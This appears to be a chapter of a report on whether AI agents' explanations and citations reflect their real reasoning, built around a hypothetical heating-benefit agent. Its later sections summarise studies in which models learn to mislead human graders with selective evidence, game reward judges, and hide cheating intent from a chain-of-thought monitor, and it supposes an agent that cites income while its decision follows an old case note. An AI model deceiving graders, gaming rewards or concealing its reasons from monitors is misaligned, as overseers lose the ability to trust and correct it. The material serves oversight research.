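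For now, investigators can use such readings to contradict a stated reason more easily than to confirm one. If suppressing "recommendation" turns a refusal into a grant, a letter that cites only the income is misleading. To confirm the letter, the investigator would have to show that the income figure caused the refusal and that nothing else in the file contributed. A lens that misses some of the processing can't rule out other contributions.

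## Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A caseworker who reviews the heating agent's refusals has the letter, the documents it cites and perhaps a few minutes. She will rarely rerun a file or look at a model's activations. The city needs her to accept the agent's output when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, which is called *appropriate reliance*. An explanation can raise her trust in the agent, or make her agree with it more often, without improving her reliance.

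### Why trust and agreement are the wrong measures

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph explaining it, three links to real and relevant web pages, or both. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

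| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted (of 308) | Wrong answers accepted (of 308) | All answers accepted (of 616) | Right final answers (of 616) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 207 | 241 | 448 | 274 |
| Explanation | 241 | 255 | 496 | 294 |
| Links | 226 | 210 | 436 | 324 |
| Explanation and links | 246 | 237 | 483 | 317 |

Participants agreed with Theta most when they saw only an explanation. They agreed least, but were right most often, when they saw only links. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept fewer wrong ones. Even with links, participants accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. This was partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more believable than its correct ones.

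Links alone would not be the best choice for every assistant. If the same acceptance rates held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, participants would reach the right answer in about 69% of cases with links alone and 74% with links and an explanation, though with the explanation they would also accept more of the assistant's errors. These figures are a rough guide, because people would probably treat a better assistant differently, but they show that the choice depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

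Trust ratings are even less informative. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw citations to random pages left over from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. The abstract reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

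Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%), and checking meant hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They trusted answers whose random citations they had checked no more than answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73 on average, not a significant difference). But Ding and colleagues never scored whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved. Even the relevant citations came from a search run after the chatbot had answered, so none of them could be faithful to how it produced the answer.

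### The cost-of-verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general account of when explanations help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The aim of combining a person with an AI system is for the two to decide better together than either would alone.
2. To achieve this, the person must follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so she has to tell these cases apart.
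3. She could do so by working out the answer herself, but then the system has saved her no effort.
4. An explanation therefore helps only to the extent that it makes the answer cheaper to verify.
5. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which usually does not verify it.

They conclude that most explanations will not improve people's decisions, even when the explanations are faithful. A maze illustrates premise 4. Checking a system's claim that a maze has a way out means solving the maze, unless the system has drawn the path, which anyone can quickly follow. Highlighted text can help in the same way. For example, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But highlighting "the special effects wowed me" does not settle whether a film review is favourable, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

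Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the system did better than either the people or the system alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly had this effect. But Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they do not describe anyone making that judgement without knowing the results. Two of the studies had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments, and Fok and Weld judged that only one of them allowed verification. That study, the successful one, was interactive, which might be the real reason for the difference in results.

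Premise 4 also seems slightly too strong, because an explanation can expose an error without verifying anything. Three of the twelve explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share just under half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Fok and Weld acknowledge such revealing flaws but think they are rare.

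The argument is about single decisions, where Fok and Weld treat faithfulness as secondary. Faithfulness matters more for predicting the agent's next decision, as the heating case showed.

Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on the outcome of the decision. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, the system makes the same prediction for both, and only one repays. Relying on the system would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the reviewer relies on whichever is more likely to be right, herself or the system. This is the better standard for forecasts. For Rule 4.2, the file already determines the correct answer, so the city can use the usual, simpler definition.

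### A quotation, a long report and a missing record

The argument is strongest when a reader can find a quotation in seconds. Suppose the heating letter quotes the ceiling from Rule 4.2 and links to that line and to the income on the payslip. The caseworker can then check the figures without reading the whole file, but she does not learn whether the file contains other payslips.

A report with fifty sources is much harder to check, even if every citation links to the right sentence. Theta's users spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. At that pace, fifty checks would take most of an hour, even for simple facts, so most reviewers would check only a sample. If 12 of the 50 citations fail, which is close to the failure rate of the best model that Onweller and colleagues tested, five random checks have about a 76% chance of finding at least one failure. One failure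 is reason enough to send the report back, but the reviewer would still have to find the others to repair it. If only two citations fail, the chance drops to 19%. Small samples become less useful as agents get better, and they never show whether the agent left out important sources.

Missing evidence is the hardest of these cases. Suppose the agent refuses a grant because it found no record of deductible housing costs. No quotation can prove that a record doesn't exist, just as one dead end doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. The caseworker would have to repeat the search. The city could make this easier by listing where the agent looked and what each search returned, so that she can spot a register it missed.

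People do overlook such gaps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

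### Time, expertise and the number of decisions

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where review fails. Thirty-six people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Although the instructions warned that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

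Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they misread it. One program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a bill. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. For the heating agent, opening the payslip link is the sort of check that almost everyone does, but asking whether the agent looked for housing costs requires some idea of what might have gone wrong.

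Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. More time probably helps, but the longer average includes time spent repairing the code, so the gap exaggerates the benefit. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests the city should choose reviewers who know the benefit rules well, whether or not they are used to working with agents.

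A long run of correct decisions may also make reviewers less careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people were in the second group and overall detection was about the same before and after an obvious failure. If the effect is real, it's a serious problem for a caseworker who sees dozens of correct letters for each wrong one.

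Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The city could similarly mix in test files with known faults and tell caseworkers afterwards which ones they missed.

The volume of decisions also limits what share of them people can review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of how much human review two systems needed to reach the same 76% reliability target. Their accuracy without review differed by 0.3 percentage points, but one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. With 10,000 applications, that is a difference of 960 reviews. A city comparing two agents should therefore check how many errors each makes and how well those errors can be singled out for review.

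*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and need to supervise agents while they run. The aquarium task gives this some support. Only two participants noticed the agent's assumption that the family did not live in Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching when the agent made it. But watching takes even more attention than reading a finished letter, and the city presumably bought the agent to save caseworkers' time.

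### Designs that make evidence easier to check

Exact quotations and highlighted passages both help readers find the relevant words faster. A program can check that a quotation appears in its source. A highlight leaves the surrounding page visible, so a reader can see, for example, that a survival figure belongs to a different drug. The evidence for both is strongest for simple factual questions, where Fok and Weld report that an extracted passage can help people outperform the system. When people judged the sentiment of reviews, highlights helped no more than showing the system's confidence.

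Links require more effort from the reader, and most of Theta's users (189 of 308) never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for all of the difference. Most people who opened an accurate source still gave the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, but they did not test this.

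Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarizing an agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked each statement to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the flowchart's poor result fits what participants wrote. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, even though it had carried out a step incorrectly.

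The researchers then built the specification into a fuller display, with highlighted evidence and links, and compared that display with the agent's ordinary trace. Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
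| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The effect on accuracy was small and very uncertain (Hedges' *g*, a standardised difference, was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers. Participants may have caught errors faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65), but the 95% interval for that effect also includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error was larger (*g* = 0.85, 95% interval 0.01 to 1.88).

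One possible cause is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the trace listed as met, even when the agent had not met it. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand, and a display that an agent filled in itself might do worse.

Showing counter-evidence should help when a claim depends on a comparison. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and a system that names the nearest one. To verify the claim, a person would need to see the shortest paths to all three exits, not just a path to the one named. For an applicant with three payslips, the letter would similarly have to show all three and their average. Fok and Weld also discuss systems that present evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. They argue for this approach but did not test it, and they warn that such designs demand more effort from the person deciding.

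If an agent states its uncertainty, reviewers could spend their limited time on the decisions that most need checking. Kim and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that some ways of expressing uncertainty improve reliance and others don't. The display with the ticks also had a yellow question mark for requirements that the agent could not confirm. The mark helps only if the agent recognises what it failed to confirm, and it may not, since it ticked some requirements wrongly.

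*HCI-EDM* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes basing an agent's explanations on its past record. The system cites similar tasks that the agent completed well, or reports that it found none and recommends human oversight. In 120 simulated delivery-planning episodes, these explanations received an average trust score of 4.62 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for chains of thought. Programs supplied the scores, and no people took part. The programs were designed to give higher scores for numerical evidence and lower scores for admissions of uncertainty. The higher average therefore largely reflects those assumptions and is no evidence that the design would help a caseworker.

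### The reviewer and the person affected

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The experiments described here share that weakness to varying degrees. Their participants were online volunteers, technology workers and people who could program, not officials deciding real cases or people appealing against decisions. Applying the findings to the caseworker and the applicant therefore requires some judgement.

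The caseworker handles many files, knows the rules and can open every document. She benefits most from anything that saves time on each decision, such as seeing the rule and the payslip side by side, with a short list of what the agent assumed or failed to find. Results from replays on a sample of files could also show her which patterns in the agent's behavior to watch for.

The applicant has only one case and good reason to spend an evening on it. She may not know the rules or have access to the file, so a link to an internal document is useless to her unless the city sends a copy. But she can easily check claims about her own life that the caseworker would have to look up. If the letter says the agent found no housing costs, the caseworker must search the registers again to check, while the applicant knows at once whether she pays rent. Listing what the agent looked for and did not find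 can therefore help her catch mistakes.

The applicant may also read more into the heating letter than it contains. Kim and colleagues found in interviews that many people, especially those who knew little about language models, took a chatbot's explanation as a roughly true account of how it reached its answer. One participant took a citation to mean that the information had come from that source. If the applicant reads the letter this way, she would not think to ask whether anything besides the payslip had counted against her.

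## Building and training agents to show their evidence

Readers often assume that an answer came from the source it cites. Developers can try to make this true by changing the order in which an agent gathers evidence and writes, or by training the agent with rewards that depend on how it handles evidence.

### Three orders of work

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, distinguish three ways of producing a cited answer.

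| Order of work | What it guarantees about use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then find sources | Nothing, since a source found afterwards cannot have shaped the answer | An extra search, which tends to find sources that agree |
| Answer and cite together | The documents could have shaped the answer, but may not have | Little extra computing, but the model may leave out sources it needed |
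| Select evidence, then answer only from it | Documents left out of the selection cannot directly affect the final step | Several model calls, and a document missed at the start stays missing |

One study tested 18 models on answering and citing together, with about 20 documents per question. It scored citations only where the answer was correct, so that wrong answers would not count as citation errors. When one document was enough, models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. Citing was harder when a question needed a chain of documents. For example, if one document says that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo and another gives the date of a coup in Kinshasa, a model might give the right date but cite only the second document. On such questions, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49.1%. A search program given the question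 and the correct answer found 70.4%, so searching for sources after answering finds more of the necessary documents than many models cite, but fewer than the best models do.

Under the benchmark's scoring, a model is supposed to cite a relevant document even if it could have stated the fact without one. A post-rationalized citation, meaning one chosen to fit an answer that didn't come from the document, can therefore get full marks.

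Unlike the other orders, selecting evidence first can keep the old case note from directly affecting the comparison, because the step that decides on the heating grant can be given only Rule 4.2 and the payslip. The note can still affect which evidence is selected. If the file held three payslips whose average was under the ceiling, an agent that had read the note might pass on only the highest one, and the next step would then refuse a household that qualifies. To prevent this, the city would also have to keep earlier recommendations from the selecting step.

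In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues have a model select passages, plan which passages belong in each sentence, and then write the sentences one at a time. A ten-sentence letter would take about twelve model calls this way instead of one.

### Does selecting evidence first keep memory out?

Selecting evidence first probably doesn't prevent a model from using facts it learned in training, because restricting its input does not remove them. When Abbas and colleagues put false values in a model's source passages, up to 15.7% of its claims still came from memory. They did not test a system that selects evidence first, which might do better because the relevant passage is harder to overlook.

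Memory can also influence the selection. A model that has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany may select a passage that gives Berlin and pass over one that gives Bonn. Its answer might then depend entirely on the selected passage, so testing only the final step would not reveal the influence of memory. An investigator should also insert a false value into a passage *before* the selection. If the model stops selecting that passage, memory is filtering the evidence.

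For simple values, the developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software copy "2,610" from the payslip into the letter. This works for a figure or a date, but not for a judgement about whether a bonus counts as income.

### Learning from people's preferences

Early systems learned to cite sources by training on people's comparisons of answers. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser to search, follow links and save quotations. The model first imitated people using the same browser. People then compared pairs of answers with their quotations, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

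The quotations made the comparisons easier, because people could check a claim against a few lines of text instead of researching it. But Nakano and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable model could pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to support its answers with quotations. The software restricted what the model could write inside a quotation, so every quotation matched its source word for word. People judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that needed longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence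 was lowest.

A claim can be false even when the quotation supporting it is exact. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. Training rewarded both systems for answers that people approved of, but not for showing that the quotation had led to the answer.

### What a reward can separate

Human comparisons are expensive, so many research agents now learn from automatic scores. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer has an advantage:

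advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

A reward that checks only the answer gives two correct answers the same score of 1, even if one cites the wrong source. Their average is also 1, so both have an advantage of zero and training doesn't favor the one with the right citation. This is why Khan and Bhuyan describe wrong citations as carrying no penalty for the agents they compared.

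A bonus of 0.3 for the right citation changes the rewards to 1.3 and 1.0. The average is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are +1 and −1. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which is 0.21 here and gives about ±0.71.) A bonus of 0.03 would produce the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. The size of the bonus matters only when the answers also differ in other ways, as in this group of four:

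| Answer | Citation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 1.3 | +1.25 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.0 | +0.67 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.3 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1.25 |

The correct answer with the wrong citation still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. A developer could instead give a reward of 1 only when the answer and the citation are both right. That answer would then get the same reward as the two wrong ones, but the agent would learn less from partly successful attempts.

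The score depends on how the developer defines "right". If it means that the source supports the answer, a model scores 1.3 whether it takes "Berlin" from the document or answers from memory and then cites the document.

### Rubric rewards for research agents

A research report has no single correct answer to check, so developers increasingly score reports against a rubric. Usually they start with a question and ask a model to write criteria for it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, argue that this misses things, because a question rarely reveals what evidence exists. They gather the evidence first:

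1. A model splits a topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and retrieves documents for each. The resulting tree has about 55 questions on average.
2. Working up from the narrowest questions, a model writes one research task and about seven criteria for it. Each factual criterion keeps its supporting documents.
3. Another model checks that the criteria fit the task and the evidence. It revised 91.5% of the examples and dropped 7.9%, which left 9,064 for training.

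The reward for a report is

0.5 × rubric score + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × amount of searching.

Sixty percent of the citation score depends on whether sources support the claims and whether claims that need a source have one. The other 40% depends on form, including how many sources the agent cites and how evenly it spreads them. In a report with 20 claims, fixing one wholly unsupported claim therefore adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.006 to the reward, if nothing else changes. Meeting one more of seven equally weighted criteria adds 0.5/7, or about 0.071. That is roughly twelve times as much, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to meet another criterion than to fix a single citation.

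The method works well by the usual measures. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 40.6 on three research benchmarks with search tools alone, 60.8 after imitating 200 example runs, and 68.3 after reinforcement learning. DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size, scored 68.2 but used about thirteen times as much computing for reinforcement learning. On the benchmark that scores citations separately, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and recall from 61.4 to 72.2.

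Two further tests suggest that the evidence tree accounts for some of the improvement. In the first, the researchers kept the training questions but had a model write new criteria without the tree. After 75 training steps, the average score was 67.1 with the tree's criteria, 64.8 with the new criteria, and 63.3 with new criteria from a model that could search first. In the second, they replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Grading with the tree's criteria did not score the original report higher in 46 cases, compared with 99 for criteria written after a search. However, the citation judge only compares each claim with its source. It doesn't remove sources to test whether the agent needed them, so the gains in citation support may or may not come with gains in faithfulness.

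*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats writing the criteria for a given question as a research task. An agent, DR-Rubric, searches for the facts a good answer would need and the mistakes people commonly make, then turns them into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that a response meets. Training on criteria from GPT-5 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.9 to 73.7 on one research benchmark and from 39.4 to 43.0 on another. But training on criteria that came with existing datasets gave scores of 73.2 and 42.6, so most of the gain may come from having specific criteria at all.

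### Credit for single search steps

A score for the finished report does not show which searches helped. GRPO normally gives every step in a run the same advantage, so a useless search becomes more likely if the report turns out well. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, use the rubric to score the steps too:

1. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with the support already found for each criterion. The page earns 0.5 per criterion for valuable new evidence, 0.2 for partial support and nothing for a repeat.
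2. The judge adds any new support to the record for that criterion.
3. A search earns the credit of the pages it found that the agent later opened. It also earns 0.1 for each criterion supported by the short preview of an unopened result.
4. The software caps each step's credit at 1, normalises the credits across all the runs for that question, and adds them to the report's advantage.

Suppose a search finds pages A and B. Page A gets a credit of 0.7 because it gives valuable evidence for one criterion and partial support for another, and the search also gets 0.7. Page B gets 0 because it only repeats page A, and a second search gets 0 because it finds nothing. If the only other run in the group has the same credits, their average and standard deviation are both 0.35, so the first search and page A each get +1, while page B and the second search each get −1. Adding a report advantage of +0.71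 brings these to +1.71 and −0.29, while the final report keeps its +0.71. Training therefore discourages the two wasted steps even though they were part of the better run.

This method averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for ordinary GRPO starting from the same model and data. Without the record of earlier support, its average on three of the benchmarks fell by 3.0 points. The agent also needed fewer steps. With a limit of eight steps, its reports scored 67.7 on held-out questions, while GRPO's highest score was 66.4, with a limit of twelve.

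The judge credits a page for what it could contribute to a good report, whether or not the report uses it. The agent could also learn not to look for confirmation if the judge treats a second independent study as a repeat of the first.

### Rewards aimed at faithfulness

Some rewards apply to the connections between evidence, reasoning and answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined search agents that had learned from correct answers alone. One of them, Search-R1, used the retrieved information properly in only 56% of its reasoning steps on a set of multi-document questions, according to a judge. Their training method, VERITAS, uses the reward

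1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses the retrieved information + 0.02 × reasoning contains the answer.

Averaged over seven datasets, the score for using retrieved information rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the score for agreement between reasoning and answer rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.5%, which suggests that the agent's reasoning scores can improve without making its answers less accurate.

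But the small judge model that supplied the reward for using information also measured the improvement. Before the training, it had matched a human's labels on 91 of 100 examples, and the agent may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. The other score only checks whether the words of the answer appear in the reasoning. Neither score involves removing a document, so an agent could discuss the payslip sensibly, refuse because of the note and still do well on both.

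Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a penalty, so that the agent would lose reward whenever its citation moved to the passage with the planted words. This needs no judge, but it needs a second run for every answer. The penalty may also be a weak training signal. If 14% of answers moved their citation, independently of each other, about 70% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one that moved. At the 2.9% they measured on web text, only 21% would. In the remaining groups no answer would be penalized, so the penalty could not distinguish between them.

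They have not trained a model this way. An agent might learn only to ignore odd phrases at the end of a passage, where they always appear in the test. Varying the position would help, but the agent could still pass the test while answering from memory.

Another approach trains a model so that its explanations predict what it does on related inputs. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can, then says penguins can't. They trained models on artificial examples whose explanations agreed with the answers to related questions. The relative improvement in consistency was 10.0% on the four datasets they trained on and 4.5% on seven others.

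The heating agent could learn from this kind of reward. Suppose only the note affects its decisions. The table compares what the agent does with what an observer would expect from each of two explanations.

| Version of the file | Agent's decision | Expected from "her income is too high" | Expected from "a caseworker recommended refusal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, 2,610 euros | refuses | refusal | refusal |
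| No note, 2,610 euros | grants | refusal | grant |
| Note, 2,310 euros | refuses | grant | refusal |
| No note, 2,310 euros | grants | grant | grant |

The explanation about income gives correct predictions for two of the four versions and the one about the note for all four, so a reward for correct predictions favours the true explanation. The agent could also earn the reward by ignoring the note, which the city would prefer. But if the training used only the top and bottom rows, both explanations would score perfectly, so the reward works only if the training cases vary the item that matters. The reward could also push an agent towards rules that are easy to explain, at the expense of legitimate exceptions.

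### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after it answered. The model had to list the instructions it should have followed, say how well it had followed them and note any uncertainty. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its score did not affect the reward for the answer.

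Keeping the rewards separate matters because a combined score can reward an agent for hiding what it relied on. Suppose the heating agent earns 1 point for a letter that cites only income, but loses 0.5 if it then admits that it relied on the note. It scores higher if it doesn't admit this. With separate rewards, admitting it doesn't lower the agent's reward.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The researchers describe the improvement from training as modest.

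A confession doesn't prevent the misbehaviour, and a model can confess only to what it can detect. It might detect that it claimed to have checked a register when it hadn't. But if the note influenced it through processing it can't report, an honest confession would still leave the note out.

### When training makes explanations more convincing and less true

The main objection is that rewarding an explanation may teach an agent to please its grader. A grader who reads only the explanation cannot see what caused the decision. The agent can therefore raise its score either by giving its real reasons or by giving reasons that look better, and training favours whichever scores higher. A grader will probably score the heating agent higher for a tidy letter about income than for an admission that it deferred to an old note.

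Experiments support the objection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which people mistook wrong answers for correct ones rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming. On the text questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Nakano and colleagues had feared something similar about quotations.

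Graders that are themselves models have the same weakness. When Xu and colleagues rewarded the use of retrieved information from the start of training, the agent's score for using it reached 0.77, compared with 0.70 when they introduced the reward later, but accuracy was lower (43.3% against 44.7%). They describe this as the agent gaming the reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a more specific case, in which models earned a point for each reasoning sentence that agreed with the source and lost one for each that did not. The models learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers had to add a penalty for repeating a point.

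The problem can also build up over several rounds of training. Mei and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model repeatedly write its own rubrics and train on them, to see when it would fail. In the fourth round its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth the training broke down. There was a warning in the third round, when the share of rewards that were either zero or almost perfect jumped from 5% to 20%. They suggest stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value.

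Not every reward for explanations backfires. The gains from VERITAS came with slightly better accuracy, and a grader that can check a claim against a document is harder to fool than one that judges whether a letter sounds reasonable. Rewards based on reruns are even harder to earn with good prose alone. But an agent can still adapt to a particular test, so developers should measure progress with tests they did not use in training.

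Some developers avoid the problem by hiding the chain of thought from graders. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), provides much of the case for this. The researchers used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote its intentions down. If graders never see the chain of thought, training does not directly reward the model for making it look acceptable.

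This practice conflicts with VERITAS, which rewards the reasoning text itself. A developer who wants to keep the chain of thought useful for detecting misbehaviour has reason not to train it for faithfulness either, at least with a grader that reads it.

Training can affect an agent's chain of thought even when graders see only the final output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write acceptable answers may start to write its reasoning in the same style. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, reasoning that looks acceptable can make an acceptable answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. For example, if graders favour heating letters that mention only income, the agent may come to discuss only income in its chain of thought.

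The practice also does not address influences that the model left out of its reasoning, and the graders' preferences can still shape the letter to the applicant. Before relying on an agent's explanations, the city should at least ask its supplier which texts the graders saw during training and what they rewarded.

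## Training agents to follow real-world rules

An agent can cite its evidence faithfully and still apply the scheme wrongly. To train the heating agent on Rule 4.2, developers have to turn a sentence in a regulation into a score, and the score leaves out some of the rule's content.

### From Rule 4.2 to a reward

The monthly ceiling of 2,400 euros in Rule 4.2 is easy to apply to someone on a fixed salary. But suppose a freelancer earned 3,400 euros in January, 1,900 in February and 1,600 in March. Her average is 2,300 euros, yet she was far over the ceiling in January, and the rule doesn't say which period counts. Getting from this rule to a reward takes five steps:

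1. **Written rule.** The council wanted to help households that struggle to pay for heating. The rule replaces that aim with one figure, so a family on 2,410 euros in a badly insulated flat gets nothing.
2. **Interpretation.** An official decides that "monthly income" means the average of the last three months, so the freelancer qualifies. The training data will no longer show that the question was ever open. If a contractor's programmer makes this choice, someone without the authority to do so has made policy.
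3. **Test cases.** Developers write files with known outcomes, such as incomes of 2,399 and 2,400 euros (the second is not *under* the ceiling), households with two earners, and qualifying applicants with an old case note. An agent can pass them all and fail on a kind of file that nobody thought of.
4. **Checker.** A program compares the agent's entry in the city's database with the expected one. It ignores how the agent got there, so a refusal that the note caused will pass if the income is also too high.
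5. **Reward.** The agent gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Refusing a family that qualifies now costs the agent exactly as much as paying one that doesn't.

The city might prefer that the agent leave the freelancer's case open and refer it to a caseworker. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a referral *r*. A guess that has probability *p* of matching the expected outcome scores *p* on average, so referring scores higher only when *p* is below *r*. If *r* is 0, the agent learns to always guess. If *r* is 0.95, it learns to refer every file on which it is less than 95% sure, which may be more than the caseworkers can handle. If nobody has settled the question, no outcome is correct, so the developers have to label those files "refer" themselves.

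Most training tasks avoid cases where the rules leave the correct outcome open. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents by reinforcement learning with simulated users, notes that requests in τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, are worded so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. This allows automatic scoring, but an agent that practises only on such tasks never has to notice when a rule leaves something open.

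### Training on the text of the rules

One family of methods trains the model on the rules as people wrote them. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known version in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024):

1. The model receives a request along with the relevant part of a written specification. It writes reasoning that refers to the specification, then an answer.
2. A judge model, which also has the specification, discards the poor examples.
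3. The developers delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in front of it.
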